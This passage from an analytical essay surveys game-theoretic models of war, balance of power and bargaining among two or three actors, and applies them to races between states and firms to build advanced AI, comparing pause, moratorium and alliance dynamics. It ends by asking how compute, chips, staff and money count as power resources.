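(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c],

which simplifies to

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.7, δ = 0.9, and each side loses 1 if they fight. The stake is then worth 10 over all periods.

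| | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 3 | 5 |
| A takes 40 per cent in every period | 4 | 6 |
| A takes nothing now and 80 per cent from the next period on | 7.2 | 2.8 |

Both actors prefer a permanent 40–60 division to war. But A will be able to get 80 per cent from the next period on, and it cannot commit to taking less. B expects this, so it fights now.

In this example B fights whenever p₂ is above about 0.46. Such a small rise is enough to cause war because A can make concessions for only one period before it becomes stronger, and one period is worth only a tenth of the stake's total value. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning rose from 0.4 to 0.7 in six steps of 0.05, B would accept peace, though A would have to leave B 95 per cent of the stake at first and a little less each time.

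A higher cost of war for B may not prevent war, because A can take advantage of it to demand more later. If B's cost were 3 instead of 1, A would eventually demand everything, and B would still do better to fight now. B would give in only if war cost it at least 5, half the value of the stake.

Fearon stresses that the declining actor fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have gained by promising restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders readier to risk war but did not cause the war alone, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

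A rising actor can avoid the problem by giving away part of its new strength, as actor 1 did when it handed over 5 units in the 1987 model. Here A would have to keep its future chance of winning below 0.46. Fearon interprets the old practice of territorial compensation the same way.

A similar problem arises when striking first gives an advantage. If A's chance of winning is 0.65 when it attacks and 0.35 when it is attacked, the difference is 0.30. If the two sides' costs of war total only 0.20, no division will keep both from attacking. Fearon considered such a large advantage rare, because the governments of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of bargains that would prevent war. Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism behind preventive wars and first strikes. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to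 war* applies both of Fearon's reasons for war to a race for AI far beyond human ability, and describes the commitment problem as the more dangerous.

### Power and benefits

Powell's 1996 model concerns private information. Two states bargain over territory, each unsure how costly the other would find a war. Let p be one state's chance of winning and q its present share of the territory. If each side's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to the value of the whole territory, the probability of war is

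|p − q| − |p − q|²,

until the gap reaches one half, after which it stays at 25 per cent.

| Chance of winning | Present share | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 80% | 0% |
| 80% | 50% | 21% |
| 50% | 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 30% | 25% |

War becomes possible when a state could expect to gain more by fighting than it has now. In the third row, the other state could rule out war by offering 80 per cent of the territory. But if its own cost of war is 0.6, it does better on average by offering 60 per cent and accepting a 20 per cent risk that its rival will fight.

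On this view, neither an even nor an uneven division of power is safer in itself. Powell suggests this may explain why statistical studies of power and war contradict one another, since they generally did not control for the division of benefits. He had no good way to measure that division either. His model also keeps power fixed, but it suggests that rapid growth is dangerous because an actor's strength can change much faster than treaties, borders and markets adjust to it.

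These models make it easier to understand Wagner's 1994 remark that every relation between power and war follows from some plausible premises.

| Premise | When war is most likely |
|---|---|
| Governments find it harder to predict the winner of an even contest | When power is even |
| The stronger actor cannot promise to stop after a first concession | When power is somewhat uneven |
| As one side demands more, the other becomes just as much readier to concede | Equally likely at any division of power |
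| The division of benefits lags behind power | When the two differ most |

Each of the four premises can be true in some disputes, so a study that averages over many disputes may find any of these patterns or none.

### When the prize is itself a source of power

Wagner also drew attention to bargains over things that make their owner stronger, such as territory. A state that gives up a province to avoid war may face a larger demand from a stronger rival the next year. In Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), actor 1 proposes a division of territory in each period, and actor 2 accepts it or fights. Each actor's chance of winning depends on how much territory each held in the previous period.

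If a little more territory always brings only a little more power, the two actors never fight. Actor 1 repeatedly asks for a slice of territory too small for actor 2 to fight over. The long-run result depends on how much each slice adds to actor 1's chance of winning a war. The table shows this for δ = 0.9 and a cost of war of 0.2 for actor 2.

| Gain in the chance of winning from one more percentage point of territory | Start at 55–45 | Start at 45–55 |
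|---|---|---|
| Half a point | Settles at 54–46 | Settles at 54–46 |
| One point | Actor 2 disappears after 225 periods | Actor 2 disappears after 275 periods |
| Two points | Actor 2 disappears after 28 periods | Actor 1 shrinks to 2 per cent |

In the first row, power changes more slowly than territory, so an actor that has given up land becomes more willing to fight for the rest, and the concessions stop near an even division. In the last row, power changes faster than territory. Each concession weakens the loser so much that it must make a larger one next time, and a small initial lead decides who survives. Fearon shows that these two patterns hold for almost any bargaining procedure, as long as the concessions all run in one direction. The pattern in the first row also requires a starting division that is not too extreme. The pattern in the last row requires one that is uneven enough,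 because near equality the result depends on the procedure. The result in the middle row is less robust, since actor 2 disappears only because actor 1 makes all the proposals.

Actors resist more when the territory at stake adds to power. If territory had no effect on strength, actor 1 in the middle row would take 2 percentage points at once and then stop. Because territory adds to strength, actor 1 can take only 0.2 points per period, but it never has to stop.

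War becomes possible when a small concession would cause a sudden jump in the recipient's power. In Fearon's example, a river separates two capitals, and whoever crosses it can conquer the rest. A dissatisfied actor 1 might be content with a small strip on the far bank, but actor 2 cannot give it up without risking everything. The Finnish government faced a similar choice in 1939, when Stalin demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland. It refused, partly because it expected further demands, and the Soviet Union attacked.

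The 1986 models have this kind of jump at half of all resources, but in those models a third actor has reason to stop anyone from passing that point.

### Slow growth can also lead to war

Gradual growth seems safe in the six-step example, but that depends on how much the actors care about the future. In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, Krainin (2015) studied shifts that last any number of periods and found that slow but persistent ones can also cause war, sometimes only after a delay.

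Suppose, for example, that the stake is worth 1 per year and that each year counts 98 per cent as much as the one before, so the whole future is worth 50. War reduces each side's payoff by 5. The rising actor's chance of winning is 30 per cent now and grows by 3 percentage points a year, reaching 75 per cent after fifteen years.

A war now is worth 30 to the declining actor, and a war next year has a present value of about 11 to the rising one. These add up to 41, so a bargain could give each of them at least as much as war would. But a war in fifteen years has a present value of about 24 to the rising actor, and 30 plus 24 is more than 50. No peaceful arrangement can satisfy both for that long, so war must break out within the fifteen years, though not necessarily in the first.

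This test predicts peace more readily than Fearon's model does, because it allows the rising actor to accept the least it could get by fighting. A government may therefore be heading for war even if it feels safe because no single year's change is alarming. Governments that look only a few years ahead have less reason to start a war.

### Three actors dividing a good

With three actors, each must also decide whose side to take. In *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), Powell let a third state join the victim of an attack, join the attacker or stay out, and found no general tendency to balance. In Krainin's *Multilateral War Bargaining* (2014), the choice involves a trade-off, because a stronger ally makes a coalition more threatening to the actor outside it but also demands a larger share of what the coalition gains.

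Suppose actor 1 attacks actor 2 at (40, 35, 25), and actor 3 must choose a side. The winners take everything and divide it according to the odds they would face in a war against each other. The table gives actor 3's expected share of all resources.

| What the odds of winning are proportional to | Actor 3 joins actor 2 | Actor 3 joins actor 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of each side's strength | 25.2% | 25.5% |
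| Strength | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| The square of strength | 23.4% | 21.8% |

Actor 3 should bandwagon in the first case, be indifferent in the second and balance in the last. The differences are small, so trust, distance or an old quarrel could easily decide its choice. This is very different from the older view that states naturally unite against the strongest.

In Krainin's model, three actors who know everything relevant and bargain only once always avoid war. Peace is possible, for example, when the odds of winning are proportional to strength and each actor's share equals its strength, here 40, 35 and 25. If actors 1 and 2 attack actor 3, they have a 75% chance of winning everything, so they can expect 75 on average, exactly what they already have. The same holds for every other war, so any losses from fighting make peace better.

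The odds are less favourable to peace if they depend on the square of strength. Actors 1 and 2 together could then expect 90 per cent from a war against actor 3, actors 1 and 3 about 78 per cent against actor 2, and actors 2 and 3 about 69 per cent against actor 1. To satisfy all three pairs, the shares would have to add up to 118 per cent. Some pair will therefore always want to attack, unless the losses from fighting are large enough to close the gap. Riker found the same problem in games of majority rule. Peace among three informed actors thus depends on how much allies gain by combining their forces.

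### Three actors choosing a policy

Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, found that war can be unavoidable among three fully informed actors even if they would keep every agreement. This differs from Krainin's result mainly because Gallop's actors must choose one policy that applies to all of them. Gallop shows that an acceptable settlement always exists when they divide a good instead.

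Each actor has a preferred policy on a line and loses more the further the outcome is from it. The winner of a war imposes its preferred policy. A neutral rule picks a policy that all three actors will accept, if one exists, so no actor gains an advantage by proposing first.

In one of Gallop's examples, actors 1, 2 and 3 prefer policies at 0, 0.1 and 1, respectively. Actor 2 has a strength of 3, and the others each have a strength of 1. War lowers the payoff by 0.1 for actors 1 and 3, and by 0.5 for actor 2.

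- Actor 3 can attack actor 1 with an even chance of winning, so the policy after such a war is 0.5 on average. Once it subtracts its cost, actor 3 will accept nothing below 0.40.
- Actor 1 can attack actor 2, whose preference is close to its own. Even if actor 3 joins in, the average policy after the war is 0.26. Once it allows for its cost, actor 1 will accept nothing above 0.36.

Every policy is therefore either too low for actor 3 or too high for actor 1. This problem never arises with two actors, because both compare a settlement with the same war, whereas actors 1 and 3 here compare it with different wars whose likely results are far apart. Actor 3 cannot gain actor 1's agreement by offering it a larger share, because there are no shares to trade. If side payments are possible, the problem may disappear.

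A third actor can also prevent war. In another of Gallop's examples, three equally strong actors prefer policies of 0, 0.5 and 1. If actor 3 stayed out, actor 1 would attack actor 2 over any policy above 0.375, while actor 3 insists on at least 0.40, so no policy would satisfy both. But actor 3 would join that war, and because actor 1 expects this, it accepts any policy up to 0.625. Gallop compares this with the Taiwan Strait, where the expectation that the United States would intervene leads China to tolerate moderate policies.

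Both kinds of dispute can arise over AI. If three governments divide up a supply of chips, they are dividing a good. If they must agree on a single limit for how capable any AI system may become, they are choosing a policy, and a government with extreme views may be impossible to satisfy.

Gallop varied the actors' strengths, preferences and costs of war by computer to see how common such deadlocks are. About 1 per cent of the cases ended in war (75,051 of 6,888,000). War was more common when preferences were further apart and less common when strengths were more unequal. The 1 per cent depends on the range of values Gallop chose, so it is not an estimate for real disputes.

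Gallop also reports that, in data on real military disputes between states, about 15 per cent of those with more than two parties became wars, compared with about 10 per cent of those with exactly three and 2 per cent of those with exactly two. The comparison does not show that a third party causes war, because serious disputes attract more participants and some states may join only once a war looks likely. Deadlocks over policy could explain part of the difference, but nothing in the simulation suggests that they explain most of it.

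### Merging instead of bargaining

These models take the initial number of actors as given. *Trilateral politics in hierarchy, war, and state formation* (McDonald and Galambos 2024) models decisions about war and political union together, and examines how third parties affect both. It generates thousands of artificial systems whose actors differ in population, ideology and tax rates, and works out what each actor would do. The results also help identify when a two-actor model is good enough because the third actor is unwilling or unable to influence the other two.

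A union can solve a commitment problem between its members, because they no longer need to trust each other's promises as separate actors, but it can create a new problem for everyone else. At (40, 35, 25), a union of actors 2 and 3 would have 60 units and be predominant. Actor 1 is safe today, but the union could overpower it. If the merger takes time, actor 1 has the same reason to attack before it is complete that a declining actor has to fight a rising one.

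## Game models of AI races, 2013 to 2026

When two actors merge, they endanger the third because they become stronger. In a race to build advanced AI, an actor can endanger everyone, including itself, by being careless. Researchers have modelled this danger since 2013, usually with two actors and no alliances.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

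A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If this exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety.

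The table applies the model's formulas to e = 1 and μ = 2, and gives the probability of disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by cutting precautions. Knowledge also adds danger, because a team that knows it is weak can try to make up for it by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level s depends only on its lead over the second team. If the lead is Δ, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of a rival that takes no precautions.

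Reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk with five uninformed teams from 60 to 20 per cent. Adding teams generally raises the risk, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

The model has no sequence of moves, so a team cannot slow down, see whether its rivals do the same and then decide what to do next. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its worst enemy. Later models change both assumptions.

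### Two firms that can respond to each other

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examined when firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the institutions that manage AI, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow the further that firm is above it. The firms can avoid this risk by *pacing*, which means moving along the threshold at speed g.

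A firm's profits grow by α for each unit of its own capability and shrink by β for each unit of its rival's. In the example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, profits grow at a rate of 1 if both firms race, 0.5 if both pace, and 0 for a firm that paces while the other races. A firm therefore loses twice as much profit growth by slowing down alone as it does when both slow down.

These two costs are the model's cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of an endless race as a single constant rate of disaster, the *effective hazard*.

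- Below 0.5, the danger is too small to justify even a joint slowdown, so the firms race.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone if the other is determined to race.
- Above 1, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

The general cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Faster safety progress lowers both because firms give up less growth by staying within the threshold. At g = 0.9, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.1 and 0.2. More patient firms are also more willing to pace if the hazard rises as the race goes on.

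Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model becomes visible, and begins to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. In the example above, with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3, pacing fails at a hazard of 0.6 if a firm can secretly gain a lead that raises its profits by more than 9 per cent. The limit rises to 30 per cent at a hazard of 0.75 and 84 per cent at 0.9, so pacing can withstand more secrecy when the race is more dangerous. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay.

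This result conflicts with the 2013 finding that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. In the 2013 model, a team can use that knowledge only to decide how many precautions to drop. In this model, the knowledge lets a firm slow down without fearing that its rival is secretly speeding up. Whether information helps therefore depends on whether firms can respond to it by holding back or only by taking more risks.

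*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), considers firms that can stop but not restart. It shows that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither continues past a certain limit. If the news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. The same can happen if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Faster news is not always better, though, because it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

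### When a state would accept a moratorium

In the next models, the players are states rather than firms, and they choose whether to race or pause rather than how fast to go. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would gain by halting work on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI.

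A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a loss of control is worth −C to both states. In the winner-takes-all version, a safe defeat is worth 0. In one example, two equal states each have a 50 per cent chance of winning if both pause. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than the 0.5 it would get from a joint pause if C exceeds about 1.6.

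| Cost of losing control | What two equal states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever the other does |

In the middle range, the states have a trust problem. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already argued that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would stop if it were sure the other would too, so reassurance can be enough to stop them both.

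If one state is well ahead, only the leader may want to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused, and C = 3. The leader then does better by pausing even if the laggard races. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing, which is worth the risk. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". The leader has less to gain by cutting corners, so its restraint is weak evidence that a joint moratorium would hold.

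They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. This may well be true, but none of the evidence measures C, and the difference between 1.5 and 2 could decide whether a pause is possible.

### When a larger disaster does not deter

Both preceding models imply that a terrible enough disaster makes actors cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks.

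Suppose deployment costs 10 and is safe with a probability of 80 per cent. If it goes wrong, each state loses 200, so the expected loss from disaster is 40 for each, whoever deploys. If a safe AGI is worth 50 to the first state to deploy and nothing to the second, deploying first yields 0.8 × 50 − 40 − 10 = −10, while letting the rival deploy yields −40. Each state therefore hurries to deploy, even though it expects a net loss.

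A state prefers to go first whenever the prize exceeds 12.5, but it expects a net gain only when the prize exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*. If the loss from the disaster is 400 instead of 200, the upper limit rises to 112.5 but the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring any state from going first.

Distrust of a rival's competence makes matters worse by giving a state more reason to deploy first. If a state thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, going first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 20. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it.

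The size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice to deploy only because a state that holds back faces the same risk from its rival's deployment. If both states could refrain, each would get 0 instead of −10, and a larger disaster would give them a stronger reason to refrain. Tan contrasts this game with RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which two players decide beforehand whether to race, and cooperation is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two models therefore differ on whether a state that waits can expect its rival to wait too, which depends more on timing and verification than on how bad a disaster would be.

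Tan suggests making the first state pay for damage or share the prize with the second. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the second state receives about 44 per cent of the value of a safe AGI. It is hard to see who would enforce such a large transfer from a state that had just gained a decisive advantage. Fearon's rising actor had the same difficulty promising future concessions.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each side sabotages the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated play is unusual, since in many games the prospect of meeting again helps players cooperate. Root finds that shared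 risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

### Four teams around a table

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, has more actors and lets them make alliances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies.

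Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects. All teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and they can keep some decisions secret. Each team has a budget and soft, hard and cyber power. A facilitator decides what happens when actions conflict.

The companies usually side with their own governments, so four actors tend to become two national blocs. Agreements are common but fragile. In one typical move, a company signs a treaty against advancing the most capable AI but secretly continues the research. Negotiations near the end often produce hasty deals that somebody breaks. When one bloc is about to win, the other may use military force to stop it.

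Often more than one team completes the most advanced AI in the last turn. Each of these teams then rolls dice to see whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If, for example, each system has a 15 per cent chance of failing, the risk of a bad ending is 28 per cent with two systems and 48 per cent with four. Most race models omit this danger because their races end with the first success.

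The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. However, the facilitators had helped to design the game, judged the players' actions and later wrote the report. They had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games, so the report draws partly on memory. Many players already worked on AI or were training to do so. The blocs and broken agreements are plausible patterns to look for, but their frequency in the game does not indicate how common they would be in the world.

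### How the two families of models differ

Balance-of-power games and race games describe different ways to lose.

| | Balance-of-power games | AI race games |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Two or more | Usually two |
| How an actor gains | It takes resources from others, or grows | It finishes first, or earns more from better AI |
| How an actor loses | A stronger actor or coalition takes its resources | A rival finishes first, or disaster strikes |
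| What holds actors back | An ally may become predominant | A disaster would harm everyone |
| Alliances | Decide who survives | Absent from the formal models |

In the 1986 games, the two weaker actors at (40, 35, 25) can join forces to stop the leader. Rivals in a race game can speed up or stop racing, but they cannot combine their resources or divide up the leader's, so the leader may finish first. Most race games also leave out theft and sabotage, though sabotage is central to Root's game. They usually reduce everything the winner might do afterwards to a single number, so they cannot show whether the losers survive as independent actors.

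Balance-of-power games have the opposite gap, because they let one actor lose everything but never all actors at once. Even in the bargaining models, war destroys value but still leaves a winner. These games therefore cannot show that a division of power that protects each actor from the others might also encourage all of them to take reckless risks.

Distrust protects weak actors in Wagner's game, but in a trust dilemma it keeps both actors racing and makes each less safe.

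### What a third actor would change

If actors cannot form alliances, a third actor mainly adds competition. Roussel and colleagues expect that more states would leave less room for a moratorium. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* that their argument for an upper limit extends to more than two firms. The next table illustrates both points.

The second column gives the probability of disaster in an example from *Racing to Ruin* if firms go as far as the model allows. In this example, firms divide a growing market according to how advanced their technology is. The other columns show results from extending the moratorium model to equal states that each start with the same chance of winning.

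| Actors | Highest probability of disaster | Cost at which a state pauses if all others pause | Cost at which it pauses even if all others race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 85% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 89% | 3.1 | 14.8 |

The danger rises with the number of actors because an actor with a small market share, or a small chance of winning, has more to gain by pushing ahead. Kaplan argued the opposite, that additional actors made the system safer because they could join a defence.

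Alliances would complicate the result. Suppose three teams in the 2013 model have capabilities of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4, everyone knows this, and e = 1. The leader's safety level equals its lead of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Now suppose, as an illustration, that two teams can merge and add their capabilities.

| Merger | Capabilities | Lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
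| Second and third teams | 1.2 and 1.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| First and third teams | 1.6 and 0.7 | 0.9 | 10% |

Balancing against the leader makes the race almost even, so the leader abandons nearly all its precautions. Bandwagoning with the leader makes the race much safer but leaves one actor far ahead of its only rival. Balancing may therefore prevent domination but make a disaster more likely. This result depends on the leader using its advantage to take more precautions. If a large lead instead encouraged it to rush towards a decisive victory, bandwagoning would be much less appealing.

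With three actors, two can also make an agreement that excludes the third. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies agreements enforced by security devices on AI chips. If the rules on the chips expire unless a majority of three states renews them, two states can refuse to renew them and make demands of the third. The two states form a minimal winning coalition like those in the 1986 theorems, but they use votes instead of armies.

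Aarne and Petrie's main calculation has only two actors. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. An actor that breaks it starts a race, which either ends in catastrophe or has one winner. If victory is worth 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent, breaking the agreement is better than keeping it only if the actor has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning when there is no catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection would make such good odds unlikely.

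The same arithmetic can illustrate what happens when two of three equal actors betray the third. If they win and divide everything equally, each ends up with 1.5 times what it had, so they too need a 74 per cent chance of winning. Their chance is 67 per cent if the odds are proportional to strength, so the agreement holds. It rises to 80 per cent if the odds depend on the square of strength, and the agreement then fails even if all three can see the betrayal at once. As in Wagner's game, the third actor's best protection may be that the other two cannot trust each other, in this case because either might try to finish first alone.

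## What counts as a power resource for an AI actor

Every result so far starts from a list of numbers such as (40, 35, 25). Applying these results to AI requires deciding which resources the numbers measure and who holds them. For the states of 1815, soldiers, revenue and population were reasonable measures. A leading AI developer has no soldiers, and most of its sources of power behave differently from land or gold.

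### The composite index

A 1972 study of war by Singer, Bremer and Stuckey measured state power with what became the Composite Index of National Capability, which is standard in statistical work. The index averages a state's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending.

The index has well-known faults. It gives its six components the same weight in every year, so steel counts as much today as it did in 1900. It also measures gross size, without subtracting what a state needs to feed and police its own people, which favours large poor countries. By this measure China overtook the United States in the 1990s, when few observers would have called China stronger.

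An average suits AI even less, because a developer needs several inputs at once. Suppose actor 1 has 80 per cent of the chips and 40 per cent of the electricity, actor 2 has the rest, and both have more electricity than their chips can use. Averaging these shares gives a 60–40 split, but working computers are split 80–20 because neither actor can use its extra electricity.

### Five requirements

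The 1986 models need a resource that actors can measure, so that they can tell who is close to holding half of the total. Actors must also be able to divide it, so that a threatened actor can hand over exactly 10 units, and to transfer it from loser to winner. Allies' amounts must add up, so that two allies with 35 and 25 units fight with 60, and the side with more must win. The next table roughly assesses how well seven candidates meet these requirements.

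| Resource | Measurable | Divisible | Transferable | Additive across allies | Decisive in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Roughly | Yes | By sale, rental or seizure | Mostly | Indirectly |
| Model weights | Only by testing the model | No | By copying, and the owner keeps the original | Hardly | Only with compute |
| Research know-how | Poorly | Partly | Yes, and the teacher keeps it | Only where allies know different things | Only with compute |
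| Staff | Numbers yes, quality poorly | Yes | Only if people agree to move | Partly | Slowly |
| Money | Well | Yes | In days | Yes | Only if chips are for sale |
| Energy | Well | Yes | Within a power grid | Within a power grid | Only with chips |
| Chip supply | Roughly | Chips yes, factories hardly | Chips yes, factories hardly | Mostly | Over years |

Money fits the first four requirements best and fails the fifth. A rich government or company may still find nobody willing to sell it the best chips. Energy has the same weakness. China has plenty of energy, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia.

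Chips can be sold abroad, and governments decide whether to allow it. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, has estimated that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chip factories are much harder to move, so whoever makes the chips still has an advantage after any single sale.

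Staff are a resource that can leave. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, another CFR analysis, writes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. If a victor seized a laboratory, the people who made it valuable might already have left for a third country.

Compute fits the role of a power resource better than anything else specific to AI, though it is harder to measure than it seems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts every chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic. But chips with equal ratings can differ in usefulness. Chinese chips, for example, run on software that Epoch AI describes as bug-prone and poorly documented, so their ratings probably overstate how useful they are.

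Whether compute adds up across allies depends on what they do with it. If they run copies of an AI model, twice the compute lets them run twice as many copies. If they train one model together, the gain may be much smaller. For example, if a model's score on some test rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, two equal allies that pool everything score only about 3 points higher than each could alone. An alliance with 60 percent of the chips may therefore have a best model only slightly better than that of a rival with 40 percent.

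Know-how also affects how much capability an actor gets from a given amount of compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations per training run, including some that advanced the frontier. A rival that judged Anthropic only by the compute used in its training runs would have underestimated the company.

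### Who holds the compute

The United States has far more AI computing power than any other country. Segal puts its share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about 75 per cent as of May 2025, and China's at 15 per cent (GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models). *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites more recent figures from Epoch AI. The United States acquired 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022, and 78 per cent of that added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips, so its share looks nearly twice as large when measured by number of chips.

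Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the companies that use compute often don't own it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Google's own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used slightly under half of Google's compute.

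The models don't account for renting. Suppose a developer rents 9 units from an owner that has 24. The developer has 9 units in a contest with an outsider but may have none in a contest with the owner, which can switch them off. Its strength therefore depends on its opponent, whereas a resource vector gives each actor the same number in every fight. The total isn't fixed either, since Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that global capacity doubles about every seven months.

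The amount of compute an actor owns also does not show how the actor uses it. Chips can earn money by answering customers' questions or improve the next model by running experiments. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how it allocates its compute. Such figures would be a better guide to future strength than a total, provided that rivals published them too.

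### Companies, states, or both

In ordinary competition, companies fit the models' definition of an actor. They choose their own research, sign their own contracts, and can go bankrupt or be bought. Segal describes the leading laboratories as geopolitical actors in their own right, partly because they understand the technology better than the officials who regulate it. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025.

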